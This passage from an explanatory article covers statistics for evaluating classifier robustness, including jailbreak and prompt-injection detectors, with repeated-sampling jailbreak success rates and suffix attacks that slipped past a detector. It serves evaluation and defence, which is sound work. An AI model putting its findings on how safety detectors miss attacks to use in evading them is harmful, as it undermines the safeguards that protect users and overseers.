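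The last two rates differ because the filter was already missing some of the spam before it was rewritten. An operator who wants to know how much rewritten spam will reach users needs the 26%. The 20% is the right rate for studying the rewriting trick, because it excludes messages that would have got through anyway.

The share of prompts that succeed without any alteration can be large. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, discuss a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts for testing chatbots. The unaltered prompts "succeeded" between 31% and 52% of the time, depending on the chatbot. One reason is that many were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. The researchers judged that only one of the ten prompts about political activities would clearly break the provider's rules if answered. Harmless prompts don't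 belong in the denominator, because a classifier that lets them through has made no mistake.

Testers need to check that the attacks work. Biswas ran hidden instructions through two language models, measured how often the models followed them, and subtracted how often the models behaved the same way without them. The prompt-injection detectors had missed most of the attacks that worked, so their misses weren't only attacks that would have failed anyway. For payments, whether an attack is valid depends on what a fraudster can change about a transaction.

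When a program judges which attacks worked, its errors shift the measured evasion rate. If the true success rate is α, and the judge labels a share T of real successes and a share F of failures as successes, the measured rate averages Tα + F(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are 60% and 46% because T and F differ between the two systems.

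### One success in many tries

An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 1%, 392 tries give a 98% chance.

Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a published comparison that reported success rates of 89% for a new jailbreaking method and 31% for an older one. The new method had 392 chances per prompt, while the older method was scored on a single answer. One of the more resistant chatbots had reportedly complied with 31% of the 160 unaltered prompts on a single try. To show the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova's team sampled 50 answers to each prompt, with the chatbot's randomness turned up, and got at least one success on 83% of them.

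Most classifiers give the same message the same score every time, so an attacker has to try different rewrites. Some messages will be easier to disguise than others, which makes the formula wrong. Suppose 10% of all rewrites get through. If every message has the same 10% chance on each rewrite, trying 20 rewrites per message gets 88% of messages through at least once. If one message in ten always gets through and the rest never do, 20 rewrites still get only 10% of messages through. The only way to find the evasion rate for k rewrites is to make k rewrites of each message and record whether any of them gets through.

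Both rates are legitimate, but they matter to different attackers. A spammer who sends a million messages cares about the rate per message, while someone who needs a single fraudulent payment to clear cares about the rate per k tries. A report should state k, and a comparison should use the same k throughout.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, counts a whole campaign as one trial when the attacker learns from each failure. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each informed by the last, has run one trial, and a second trial means starting again with a different person or seed and nothing carried over. Kaur also gives an example of a report that leaves the unit unclear. In its published description of the chatbot Claude 2, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts drew an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five answers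 per prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate a rate per prompt but not a rate per answer, which is closer to what users experience.

### Margins of error for independent attacks

A test on a sample of attacks only estimates the true evasion rate. The uncertainty is usually given as a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. For n independent attacks and an observed rate p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the textbook interval is p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The original spam test, with 80 evasions in 1,000 attacks, has a standard error of 0.86 percentage points and an interval from 6.3% to 9.7%.

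That method fails when no attack gets through. With p = 0 the standard error is also zero, so the interval implies that the classifier is perfect. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows such intervals shrinking to zero width on a real test with 20 questions.

If none of n independent attacks evades the classifier, the 95% upper limit on the true evasion rate is simple to calculate. At a true rate of p, the chance that all n attacks fail is (1 − p)^n, and the upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For 300 attacks, the limit is 0.99%. A classifier that misses one attack in a hundred would still catch all 300 about one time in twenty.

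This limit is approximately 3/n. Drug-safety specialists use the same rule when a trial finds no cases of a side effect, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. For zero evasions in 30 attacks, the limit is 9.5%. Kaur gives limits of 0.57% for zero in 520 and 0.14% for zero in 2,100. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 attacks with no evasions.

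For small samples with some evasions, the Wilson interval is a better choice than the textbook one:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The Wilson interval works roughly as if the tester had seen two extra evasions and two extra detections, which pulls extreme results towards the middle. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) compares it with the textbook interval for a detection rate of 88% on 30 examples. In terms of evasion, the textbook interval runs from 0.4% to 23.7% and the Wilson interval from 4.5% to 28.1%. The difference matters most at the upper end, where the textbook method understates how high the evasion rate might be. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time even with 100 examples.

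### Many variants of a few attacks

These formulas assume independent attacks, but testers often generate many variants of each original attack. If one rewrite of a scam gets past the classifier, other rewrites of the same scam probably will too, so each extra rewrite adds less information than a new scam would.

Suppose the 1,000 test messages are 20 rewrites of each of 50 originals, and 10% get past the classifier. The within-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how similar the outcomes are for rewrites of the same original. It is 0 if the outcomes are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. At ρ = 0.5, a rewrite has a 55% chance of getting through if another rewrite of the same original did, compared with 10% for a message picked at random.

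The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of the estimate. With m variants per original, it equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which here is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. Dividing 1,000 by 10.5 gives an effective sample size of about 95. The standard error rises from 0.95 to about 3.1 percentage points, and the textbook interval widens from 8–12% to 4–16%.

Generating more variants of the same originals barely increases the effective sample. With 50 originals and a correlation of ρ = 0.5, it can never exceed 50/0.5 = 100, however many rewrites are added. Ten rewrites of each of 100 originals, 1,000 messages in all, would give an effective sample of 182. A team with a fixed budget should therefore spend it on finding new originals. Even a weak correlation matters when each original has many variants. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, from medical statistics,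 gives an example in which a correlation of 0.01 in groups of 1,000 makes the standard error 3.3 times as large.

In practice, correlations can be much higher than 0.5. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of language models on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The within-rule correlation is about 0.9 and the design effect is about 40, which leaves an effective sample of about 130. For a model that gets 75% right, the margin of error grows from 1.2 to 7.5 points, which is too wide to separate the three leading models.

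A team can also calculate the standard error directly from its results, without choosing a value for ρ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula that starts with the ordinary squared standard error and adds a correction for related variants. For every pair of variants from the same original, the two outcomes' differences from the overall rate are multiplied together, and the correction is the sum of these products divided by n². If variants of the same original tend to succeed or fail together, the correction is positive and the interval widens. On one reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller's clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

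Bowyer and colleagues found that this method also gives intervals that are too narrow when the sample is small. For grouped data, Anglin recommends both using the effective sample size and replacing 1.96 with a larger multiplier that depends on the number of groups. The multiplier is 2.01 for 50 originals and 2.78 for five. With both corrections, the Wilson interval for the 50 scams runs from about 5% to 18%. Kaur warns against putting an effective sample size into the exact binomial interval, which is defined only for whole numbers of independent trials, and suggests modeling the correlation directly.

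Clustering also makes a result of zero evasions weaker evidence of robustness. If none of the 1,000 rewrites evades the classifier, the upper limit on the evasion rate is 0.3%, assuming the attacks are independent. But if all rewrites of the same original succeed or fail together, the test effectively includes only 50 attacks, and the upper limit is 5.8%.

### Claims about future attack families

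The same reasoning applies to attack families. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the need for a clustering adjustment depends on how the data were sampled or the experiment was designed. If a team tests thousands of attacks from six families and wants to know only about those families, it can analyse the attacks within each one. If it wants to predict the evasion rate of a seventh family, its sample size is six, however many attacks it tested.

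The margin of error for an evasion rate can be much larger when attack families, rather than individual prompts, are treated as the sample. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested jailbreak detectors, most of which read a language model's internal activity, on twelve families of published jailbreaks. One detector, MTK, had evasion rates between 4% and 99.8% across the families when used with Llama-3-8B at a target false-positive rate of 5%. Its rate across all 3,730 prompts was 25%, with a margin of error of 1.4 points if the prompts are treated as independent. Treating the twelve family rates as the sample gives an average of 26% with a margin of 18 points, so the average over all such families could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 44%. The rate for a single new family could fall outside that range.

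Even twelve overstates the number of distinct attack families, since three of them use the same persuasion technique with prompts written by different language models. The family with the 99.8% evasion rate consisted of 500 copies of a single request, each followed by a different string of characters. To check that the result didn't depend on that request, the researchers put 850 different requests into the same format, and MTK missed 99.3% of them.

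A narrow interval around a pooled score can give the same false reassurance. Fomin reports a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the AUROC over all withheld datasets, but the share of attacks caught ranged from 43% to 99% across the datasets that contained only attacks. The interval describes the precision of the pooled score on those 17 datasets, and the score on an eighteenth could fall far outside it.

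Suppose a classifier counts as failing on a family if more than half of that family's attacks get through, and it passes on all six families tested. By the same calculation as for zero evasions, up to 39% of families could still defeat it. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 families, more than almost any team has.

These calculations also assume that future families resemble a random draw from the same population as the tested ones. Attackers look for whatever works, so new families may well be harder to detect. An interval based on families is better than one based on messages, but it still doesn't predict the evasion rate for future attacks.

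### Average, traffic-weighted and worst-family rates

A team with a rate for each family can summarise them in several ways. Take the first run of the invented spam filter from the opening section, and suppose the families make up these shares of incoming spam:

| Withheld family | Evasion rate | Share of spam |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words | 9% | 80% |
| Padding with words from legitimate mail | 14% | 19% |
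| Text hidden in an image | 86% | 1% |

The plain average evasion rate is 36%, the traffic-weighted average is 11%, and the worst-family rate is 86%. The traffic-weighted average estimates how much spam would get through if the mix of attacks stayed the same. The mix would soon change, because spammers would notice that images work. If half of the other spam switched to images, the weighted rate would rise to 48% without any change in the filter. The worst-family rate estimates how much would get through if spammers all switched to the most effective attack family.

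The plain average weights every family equally, which makes sense if a team has no idea what attackers will do next. Weighting by the number of test examples is also common, but those numbers usually reflect what was easy to collect rather than what attackers send. Weighting by example count raises the average detection rate of Zaro's boosted trees on withheld families from 40% to 70%.

An average can also hide a drop in evasion for one family and a rise for others. MTK compares each prompt with a stored bank of harmless and malicious examples. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of the malicious examples with prompts resembling the family it had missed. With the model Vicuna, the evasion rate for that family fell from 99% to zero, while the average for the other eleven rose from 44% to 51%. The average over all twelve therefore fell by less than two percentage points.

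Small samples can inflate the worst-family rate by chance. Suppose a classifier misses exactly 10% of every family, and a team tests ten families with 20 independent attacks each. There is a 36% chance that at least one family will show an evasion rate of 25% or more. Which family ranks worst therefore depends partly on chance. A team can set a minimum family size for the comparison, publish an interval for each family's rate, and retest the worst family on new attacks.

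### Comparing classifiers at the same false-positive rate

If one filter misses 8% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, and another misses 4% at 3%, the second might be better or might just have a lower threshold. To find out, a team sets each filter's threshold so that both flag the same share of the same legitimate inputs. If one filter gives only yes-or-no answers, the team can adjust the other to match its false-positive rate.

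The legitimate inputs used to set the threshold must resemble real traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold for a 5% false-positive rate in two ways. With the threshold set on a curated collection of instructions, MTK missed only 3.5% of attacks on the model Llama-2, averaged over attack families, but wrongly flagged 24% of harmless prompts from real users. With the threshold set on real users' prompts, it missed 43% of attacks and wrongly flagged 5.4% of such prompts. Comparing the two versions' evasion rates would have looked fair because both had a nominal false-positive rate of 5%.

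The threshold also has a margin of error. With 200 independent legitimate inputs and a 5% target, the standard error of the true false-positive rate is about 1.5 points, so the rate could easily be 3% or 7%. With 20,000 inputs and a 1% target, the standard error is 0.07 points. Clustering matters here too, since a thousand emails from ten newsletters provide little information about other mail. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) shows that the relevant correlation is in whether inputs from the same group fall on the same side of the threshold, which may differ from the correlation between their scores. In one collection of documents, 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent ones for setting a threshold at the median, but about 621 at the 95th percentile.

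A small error in the threshold can greatly change the measured evasion rate when an attack family's scores are close together. For the suffix attacks on Llama-2, MTK's evasion rate dropped from 89% to zero as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. Reporting the evasion rate at several false-positive rates shows such jumps. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports it at 1%, 5% and 10%.

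The same bunching explains how a detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless. Suppose every attack scores higher than 92% of legitimate inputs, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the threshold lies above 95% of legitimate scores, so the detector catches no attacks, though it would catch all of them at 9%. The AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would use.

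The surgical-robot monitor in *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026) makes 15,850 decisions an hour. A false-positive rate of 1% would produce about 158 false alarms an hour, so only very high thresholds are practical.

The AUROC can even rank detectors in the wrong order for an operator who must limit false positives. On Llama-2, MTK had an average AUROC of 0.935, while a simple filter that flags unusual-looking text had 0.574, not much better than guessing. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, both did poorly, but the filter did slightly better, catching an average of 17% of attacks across the twelve families compared with 12.5% for MTK. The filter was useless against most fluent attacks but caught every suffix attack.

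Once the false-positive rates match, testing both classifiers on the same attacks makes the comparison more precise. Suppose filter A misses 80 of 1,000 independent attacks and filter B misses 60, a difference of two percentage points. If the team treats these as two separate samples, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 4.2 points, so the filters might be equally good. But if both filters miss the same 50 attacks, A alone misses 30 and B alone misses 10. Miller recommends analysing the difference on each attack, which removes the variation from attacks that are hard or easy for both. The interval then runs from 0.8 to 3.2 points, so B is better on attacks like these. This conclusion applies only to the two trained models. A claim about how they were trained must also allow for variation between training runs, for example by resampling runs and test inputs together, as Sellam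 and colleagues do.

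## Checking that the attacks were strong enough

A low evasion rate can mean that the classifier is strong or that the attacks were weak. A confidence interval doesn't show which is true, because it only describes how precisely the team measured the evasion rate of the attacks it ran. Suppose a program alters 1,000 fraudulent payments and gets 20 of them past a classifier. A better program might get 600 of the same payments past it under the same limits.

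Most of the evidence on this problem comes from image classifiers, which an attacker fools by making small changes to a picture. Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. High robust accuracy corresponds to a low evasion rate. A defence is any method meant to make a classifier harder to fool.

### Size, effort and random changes

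The size of an attack is the largest change it may make to an input, and its effort is the number of steps or tries it gets. Varying the size and comparing the attack with random changes can expose a weak one. Here are invented evasion rates for a fraud classifier, with size measured as a share of each feature's range:

| Largest change allowed | Random changes | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
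| None | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 5% | 3% | 3% | 14% |
| 20% | 5% | 6% | 58% |
| No limit | 35% | 37% | 100% |

Attack A hardly beats random changes, so its search isn't working. Even with no limit on its changes, it fails on 63% of payments, although it could succeed on every one by copying a legitimate payment that the classifier accepts. Such a copy is not a feasible attack, but a working search should find it. Attack A's 3% success rate is therefore almost no evidence that the classifier is robust. Attack B passes both checks, so at least 14% of the payments can evade the classifier with changes of up to 5%.

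The evasion rate should never fall as the size limit rises, because the smaller changes are still allowed. If it does fall, the search is faulty.

In *TabAttackBench*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of comparison on tabular data. They tested five attacks on four types of model and eleven datasets, with random noise as the baseline. For the attacks with a size limit, they scaled every numerical feature to between 0 and 1 and raised the limit in steps from 0 to 1. The result at a limit of 0 is the model's error rate without any attack, which was 36% for logistic regression on a set of particle-physics records, for example. On census and criminal-justice records, two of the attacks were consistently less effective than the other three, so a team that had run only those two would have overestimated its models' robustness.

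Random changes are also a poor substitute for a real attack. Kang and colleagues found that random snowfall drawn over a picture barely affected image classifiers. When a program optimised the snowflakes to fool the classifiers, lighter snow caused confident errors.

A team can check whether an attack ran for enough steps by increasing the number until the evasion rate stops rising. Kang and colleagues gave their attacks 200 steps, repeated the tests with 50 and found only minor differences. A plateau like that means more steps would add little, but a different attack might still do better.

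### A model with a planted weakness

Another check is to run the attack on a model it should break, such as an undefended image classifier. A competent attack should reduce that classifier's robust accuracy to about zero. However, the same attack may still fail on a defended model because the defence interferes with its search for inputs that fool the model. Many attacks follow the gradient, which shows how the model's output responds to a small change in each part of the input. Some defences make the gradient useless while leaving the model as easy to fool as before.

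In 2022, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues proposed a way around this in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They plant a weakness in the defended model itself and check whether the attack finds it. For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the image. Some lie well inside the size limit and others exactly at it.
2. Keep all of the defended network except its last layer. Train a new last layer to separate the copies inside the limit from those at the limit.
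3. Check that the new layer separates them perfectly. If it does, every copy at the limit is a successful attack, because it is within the permitted size and the model classifies it differently from the original.
4. Run the original attack, unchanged, on the modified model.
5. Run a random search with about the same number of tries.

The test score is the share of images for which the attack finds an adversarial example. Since at least one exists for every image, a good attack should score close to 100%, and the researchers set the pass mark at 95%. If random search scores nearly as high as the attack, the test was too easy for a pass to show much about the attack's strength.

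The researchers applied the test to the published evaluations of 13 defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and the team then broke the other two. In one case, the original attack found the planted weakness in only 4% of images. The evaluation code had left part of the network in training mode, which changed the model's behaviour during the attack. After the researchers fixed that and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found the weakness in 100% of images, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60% to 1% or less.

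The other defence added a detector that rejected suspicious images, but the original attack was not designed to evade it. An attack that targeted the classifier and the detector together cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test, so passing doesn't prove that an evaluation is sound. One attacked the model's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test can't catch that error because the modified model makes no mistakes. In the other, the planted weakness was so easy to find that random search succeeded more than 75% of the time. Failing the test also doesn't invalidate a successful attack. Four of the improved attacks failed it even though they had already broken the defences.

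Zimmermann and colleagues advise developers to design similar tests for their own systems. For a fraud classifier, a team could train a copy to accept any payment with a certain combination of amount and time of day, provided the attack is allowed to change both. An attack program that can't find this gap is unlikely to find accidental ones.

### Six ways for an attack to fail

A planted weakness shows that an attack is failing but not why. In the same year, *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues) listed six common faults in gradient-based attacks, with a warning sign and a remedy for each. The "loss" in the table is the number that the attack is designed to reduce.

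| Fault | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives no usable gradient | The gradient is zero or can't be computed | Replace the part that blocks it with a smooth approximation |
| The gradient is mostly noise | Tiny random changes to the input shift the loss by 10% or more | Average over many random variations |
| The program discards its successes | An earlier step fooled the model, but the last one did not | Keep the best result instead of the last |
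| The search stops too early | At least 1% of the total improvement came in the last ten steps | Use more steps or larger ones |
| The attack ignores part of the defence | It fools a simplified stand-in but not the real model | Attack the whole system |
| The search gets stuck | It fails even with no limit on size | Change the loss |

The third fault affected a popular attack in all four of the most widely used Python attack libraries. The researchers check for the first two faults on a few inputs before running the full attack, because an attack without a usable gradient would waste time.

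They re-evaluated seven defences whose original tests had shown robust accuracies between 32% and 95%. After they fixed the faults in those tests, none exceeded 9%. One defence had scored 48% against a ten-step attack but fell to zero when the attack ran for 100 steps. For comparison, they tested a model trained on attacked images, which set off none of the warnings and kept a robust accuracy of 48%.

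The first two checks apply only to attacks that use gradients. A random forest has no useful gradient because its output changes in jumps, so a team attacking one must search using the model's scores or decisions. The team can still check whether the search discards successes, stops too early or fails even with no limit on the size of the changes to the input. Pintor and colleagues point out that a stronger attack may still exist when no check gives a warning, just as a program can pass its tests and still have bugs.

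### What evaluators recommend now

Since 2020, many researchers have relied on AutoAttack, a package of four attacks with fixed settings. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), AutoAttack's creators used it to re-test more than 50 defended models. In all but one case, they measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported, often by more than ten percentage points. But a standard package can be too weak for an unusual defence. In tests by Pintor and colleagues, one defence had robust accuracies of 35% and 28% against two of AutoAttack's attacks, run separately, but only 9% against an attack adapted to that defence.

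The current advice is to use several attacks, because different attacks succeed on different inputs. Suppose attack A needs changes of size 2, 5 and 9 to fool a model on three images, and attack B needs 6, 3 and 9. With a size limit of 4, each attack alone fools the model on one image, but together they fool it on two. The attack frontier is the smallest successful change that any available attack finds for each input, which in this example is 2, 3 and 9.

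*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compares 102 attacks with this frontier, giving each the same number of passes through the model. An attack scores 100% if it matches the frontier at every perturbation size. One version of a standard attack scored 90.9%, while another library's version of the same attack scored 26%. The researchers trace such gaps to details like the number of restarts and advise users to check the code of any attack they borrow. A team that used the second version could have greatly overestimated its classifier's robustness.

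Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, recommend reporting robust accuracy over the whole range of sizes, since a ranking at one size may not hold at another. When they varied the size limit, 17 of 20 models for one image dataset moved at least five places in the ranking. They also used 17 defended models to choose combinations of attacks that fit a fixed computing budget, then tested the combinations on 13 other models. The combinations' average gap to the frontier was almost the same in both groups, so they were not just tuned to the first 17 models.

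The frontier includes only the attacks in the pool, so a combination that comes within 1% of it may still be far from the strongest possible attack. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues built 576 attacks by recombining parts of known ones and tried them on seven datasets. The best attacks varied with the dataset, how the model had been trained and what the attacker was allowed to change. A fraud team therefore can't assume that the strongest attack on images will also be the strongest on payment records.

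### The Unforeseen Attack Robustness score

Kang and colleagues combined varied attack sizes with withheld attacks in a score called Unforeseen Attack Robustness, or UAR. For an attack A at six sizes, ε₁ to ε₆, it is:

UAR(A) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁) + … + Acc(A, ε₆)] ÷ [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)]

Acc is the tested model's accuracy against an attack of that size. ATA, the adversarial training accuracy, is the best accuracy the researchers could get at that size by training a standard network on attack A. Dividing by ATA adjusts for some attacks being harder to resist than others, so a model that scores 100 does as well as models trained on the attack.

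The next table applies the formula to an attack that warps the image. The reference accuracies come from the researchers, but the tested model's accuracies are invented.

| Size of warp | Reference accuracy (ATA) | Tested model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 85.9% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 70% |
| 2 | 78.1% | 40% |
| 4 | 75.6% | 15% |
| 8 | 57.0% | 5% |
| 16 | 22.5% | 0% |
| Sum | 402.3 | 210 |

The score is 100 × 210 ÷ 402.3, or about 52. With only the two smallest attack sizes, it would have been 89. To avoid such distortions, Kang and colleagues start at a size that barely lowers the accuracy of a model trained on the attack, and stop once that accuracy drops below 25% or the images start to confuse people.

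The researchers trained 48 models, each on one of eight attacks, and tested every model on all eight. The table shows two of these models and an undefended one. The first attack limits how much any single pixel can change, and the second limits how much the image can change overall. The last column shows the average UAR over six other attacks, which none of the three models was trained on.

| Training | Accuracy without attack | UAR, per-pixel attack | Average UAR, six unseen attacks |
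|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Per-pixel attack, largest size | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Overall-change attack, second-largest size | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Training hard against the per-pixel attack gave a score of 88.1 on that attack but only 31.8 on the unseen ones, below the 42 from the milder training described earlier. Training against the overall-change attack generalised better. Training against both attacks at once took twice as much computation and raised the average only from 50.7 to 50.9.

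A spam team can calculate a similar ratio from a leave-one-family-out test by dividing the detection rate on a withheld family by the rate after training on that family. But the ratio shouldn't replace the evasion rate, because a filter that catches 10% of a family both before and after training on it would score 100%.

In a later version of the paper, Kang and colleagues expanded their collection to 19 attacks and chose eight as the core test. Four of the original six unseen attacks stayed in the core set, including the warp and the snow. The new attacks include a wood-grain pattern and coloured polygons. The new score, UA2, is the average accuracy under the eight attacks at one medium size, and it is not divided by a reference.

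### Why a fixed set gives only a lower bound

An adaptive attacker with the same access and limits can try every attack in a fixed test set and then keep going, so it will succeed on at least as many inputs as the fixed set does. If the fixed set has an evasion rate of 8%, such an attacker can get at least 8% of inputs past the classifier, give or take sampling error, but the result doesn't rule out 80%. This lower bound doesn't apply to attackers with less access. If the test attacks used the full model, a spammer who can only send messages and see which ones arrive may succeed less often.

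A defence can be much less robust than its original tests suggested. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences. The developers of nearly all of them had already tried adaptive attacks, yet the researchers broke all 13 and substantially lowered their accuracy. Some of the original tests had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

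For each defence, Tramèr and colleagues read the paper and code, guessed where the defence might fail, built an attack on that point and revised it after each attempt. Their attacks were consistently simpler than the developers' own. No single strategy would have worked on all 13 defences, and they concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

Scionis and colleagues' automatically chosen attack combinations worked well on models that had played no part in the selection, but those models were mostly ordinary networks trained on attacked images. Many of the 13 defences, by contrast, had unusual components that disrupted standard attacks. Automated attacks are a reasonable starting point for an ordinary classifier, but a system with several filters, hand-written rules or random elements also needs someone to study how it works and design attacks for it. For safeguards on AI agents built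 on language models, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that most evaluations use a fixed attack strategy and that defences typically do worse when attackers can adapt.

### How reuse wears out a withheld set

A held-out set of attacks becomes less informative each time a team uses it to make a decision. Suppose 20 versions of a spam filter all have a true evasion rate of 10%, and the team tests each on 300 independent attacks. If the measurement errors are unrelated, the version with the lowest measured rate will appear to miss only about 7%. Versions of one filter tend to miss the same messages, which makes this effect smaller, but the chosen version's measured rate will still be somewhat too low.

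Learning from the withheld messages that got through does more damage to the test. An engineer who reads those messages and adds a feature to catch them has adapted the filter to that attack family, even if none of the messages enter the training data. The evasion rate on the set then falls faster than the rate for attacks that nobody on the team has studied.

Kang and colleagues ask developers not to train on their test attacks. In the later version of their paper, they also set aside the 11 attacks outside the core test for tuning defences and for fuller evaluations. Attack families that a company reserves for a final test can also become less useful as tests once the team has used them. Once a family has guided a fix, it belongs with the families used for tuning, and the team needs a new one to replace it. If the team records how often it has consulted each set, readers can judge how far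 that use has weakened the set as a test.

Despite these problems, there is a case for keeping fixed attack sets alongside adaptive attacks, because they keep results comparable. If a team attacks version 1 of a filter with one method and version 2 with a new one, a higher evasion rate could come from a weaker filter or a better attack. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) says that public leaderboards with predefined attack settings made research on defences comparable and reproducible. The same applies to comparisons between retraining runs, since an attack tuned against one run may work less well on the next.

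In the first version of Kang and colleagues' paper, training against overall changes to the image scored 50.7. In the later version's baseline comparison, the best model trained this way scored 13.9. The score fell because the later version used different attacks, a different formula and a harder set of images, not because the training method had become worse.

A team can use a fixed set of attacks to track changes between versions and a fresh adaptive attack to estimate how much a determined attacker could get through. When it adds new attacks to the fixed set, it should also run them on the previous version of the classifier, so at least two versions have results on both the old and new sets.

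## Retraining the classifier: what to vary and how many times

A spam team can decide whether to release a particular filter by testing that filter alone. If the team releases the model from the first run in the opening section's invented results, its evasion rate for padded messages is 14%, even though two of the other four runs let through about 70%.

Retraining tests whether the recipe tends to produce weak models. This matters to a team that retrains regularly, is comparing two recipes, or is deciding whether to fix a weakness by adding data or just training again. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a result on a stress test, which uses inputs designed to expose a particular weakness, applies only to the trained model tested, so a claim about a learning method requires results from several seeds.

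### What to change between runs

Many classifiers start from a pretrained base, a general model that someone has already trained on a large amount of data. The team then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on the task at hand. Chance enters at both stages, and also through the data:

| What changes between runs | What stays the same | What the run-to-run spread reflects |
|---|---|---|
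| Nothing, not even the seed | Everything the team controls | Hardware and software effects |
| Starting weights and example order | Data, labels and base | Chance in training |
| The sample of training examples | Data source, labelling rules and base | Which examples the team happened to collect |
| The pretrained base | Data and labels | Chance in pretraining |
| The labels | Inputs and base | Differences between labellers |

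A team should vary whatever will vary in practice. If it retrains every Monday on the latest spam but always starts from the same base model, it should change the random seed and the training sample and keep the base model. A researcher who claims that a type of model resists padding has to change the base model as well. Changing several things at once shows the total spread in results but not where it comes from. If the total is too large, the team can vary one thing while holding the rest fixed and see how much spread remains.

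Runs with the same seed can differ even on the same hardware. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025), a study of object recognition, attributes this to graphics processors, which don't always carry out parallel operations in the same order. Two or three repeats with one seed show how large the effect is.

To vary the sample without collecting new data, a team can draw examples at random from its pool, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the pool. Each sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, so the models may be slightly weaker than one trained on the whole pool. If the pool contains near-copies, the team should draw whole campaigns instead of single messages. To vary the labels, it can ask a second group of reviewers to label the same messages. A large change in the evasion rate would mean that the filter's robustness depends on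 who labels the messages.

### How independent the runs are

Retraining runs that share the same data and base model are independent only in a limited sense. They show the range of classifiers that this combination can produce, but adding more runs won't show what different data would have produced.

Results can vary widely even when little changes between training runs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times from the same base, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and on the ordinary test all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then used sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shared words. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that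 the lawyer visited the doctor. On pairs like this one, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

That spread was concentrated in one of the stress test's six main categories, and the models were fairly consistent on the other five. A team that looked only at the overall score could have missed the problem, so it helps to calculate the spread separately for each attack family.

D'Amour and colleagues extended the experiment to the base. They took five versions of a larger BERT that differed only in their pretraining seeds and fine-tuned each one 20 times. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test. For each stress test, the researchers report a statistic F, which compares the variation between bases with the variation among models from the same base. With 20 models per base, the share of the variance that comes from the base is about (F − 1)/(F + 19):

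| Test | F | Share of variance from the base |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 1.7 | 3% |
| Shared-word test used by McCoy and colleagues | 5.0 | 16% |
| Standard test with spelling errors added | 25.1 | 55% |

Five bases are too few to estimate the shares precisely, but the contrast is large. Results from runs that share a base are correlated, as are results from rewrites of the same original scam. For the spelling test, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.55, or about 11.4, so the 100 runs give about as much information on the recipe's average as nine runs, each from a different base.

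Sellam and colleagues measured how often pairs of models with different fine-tuning seeds gave the same answer. On ordinary examples, two models from the same base agreed 93.6% of the time, and two from different bases agreed 90.1% of the time. On the hard cases in the shared-word test, the figures were 88.3% and 81.9%. On both sets, using different bases raised disagreement by about half, so most of the disagreement was already present between models that shared a base.

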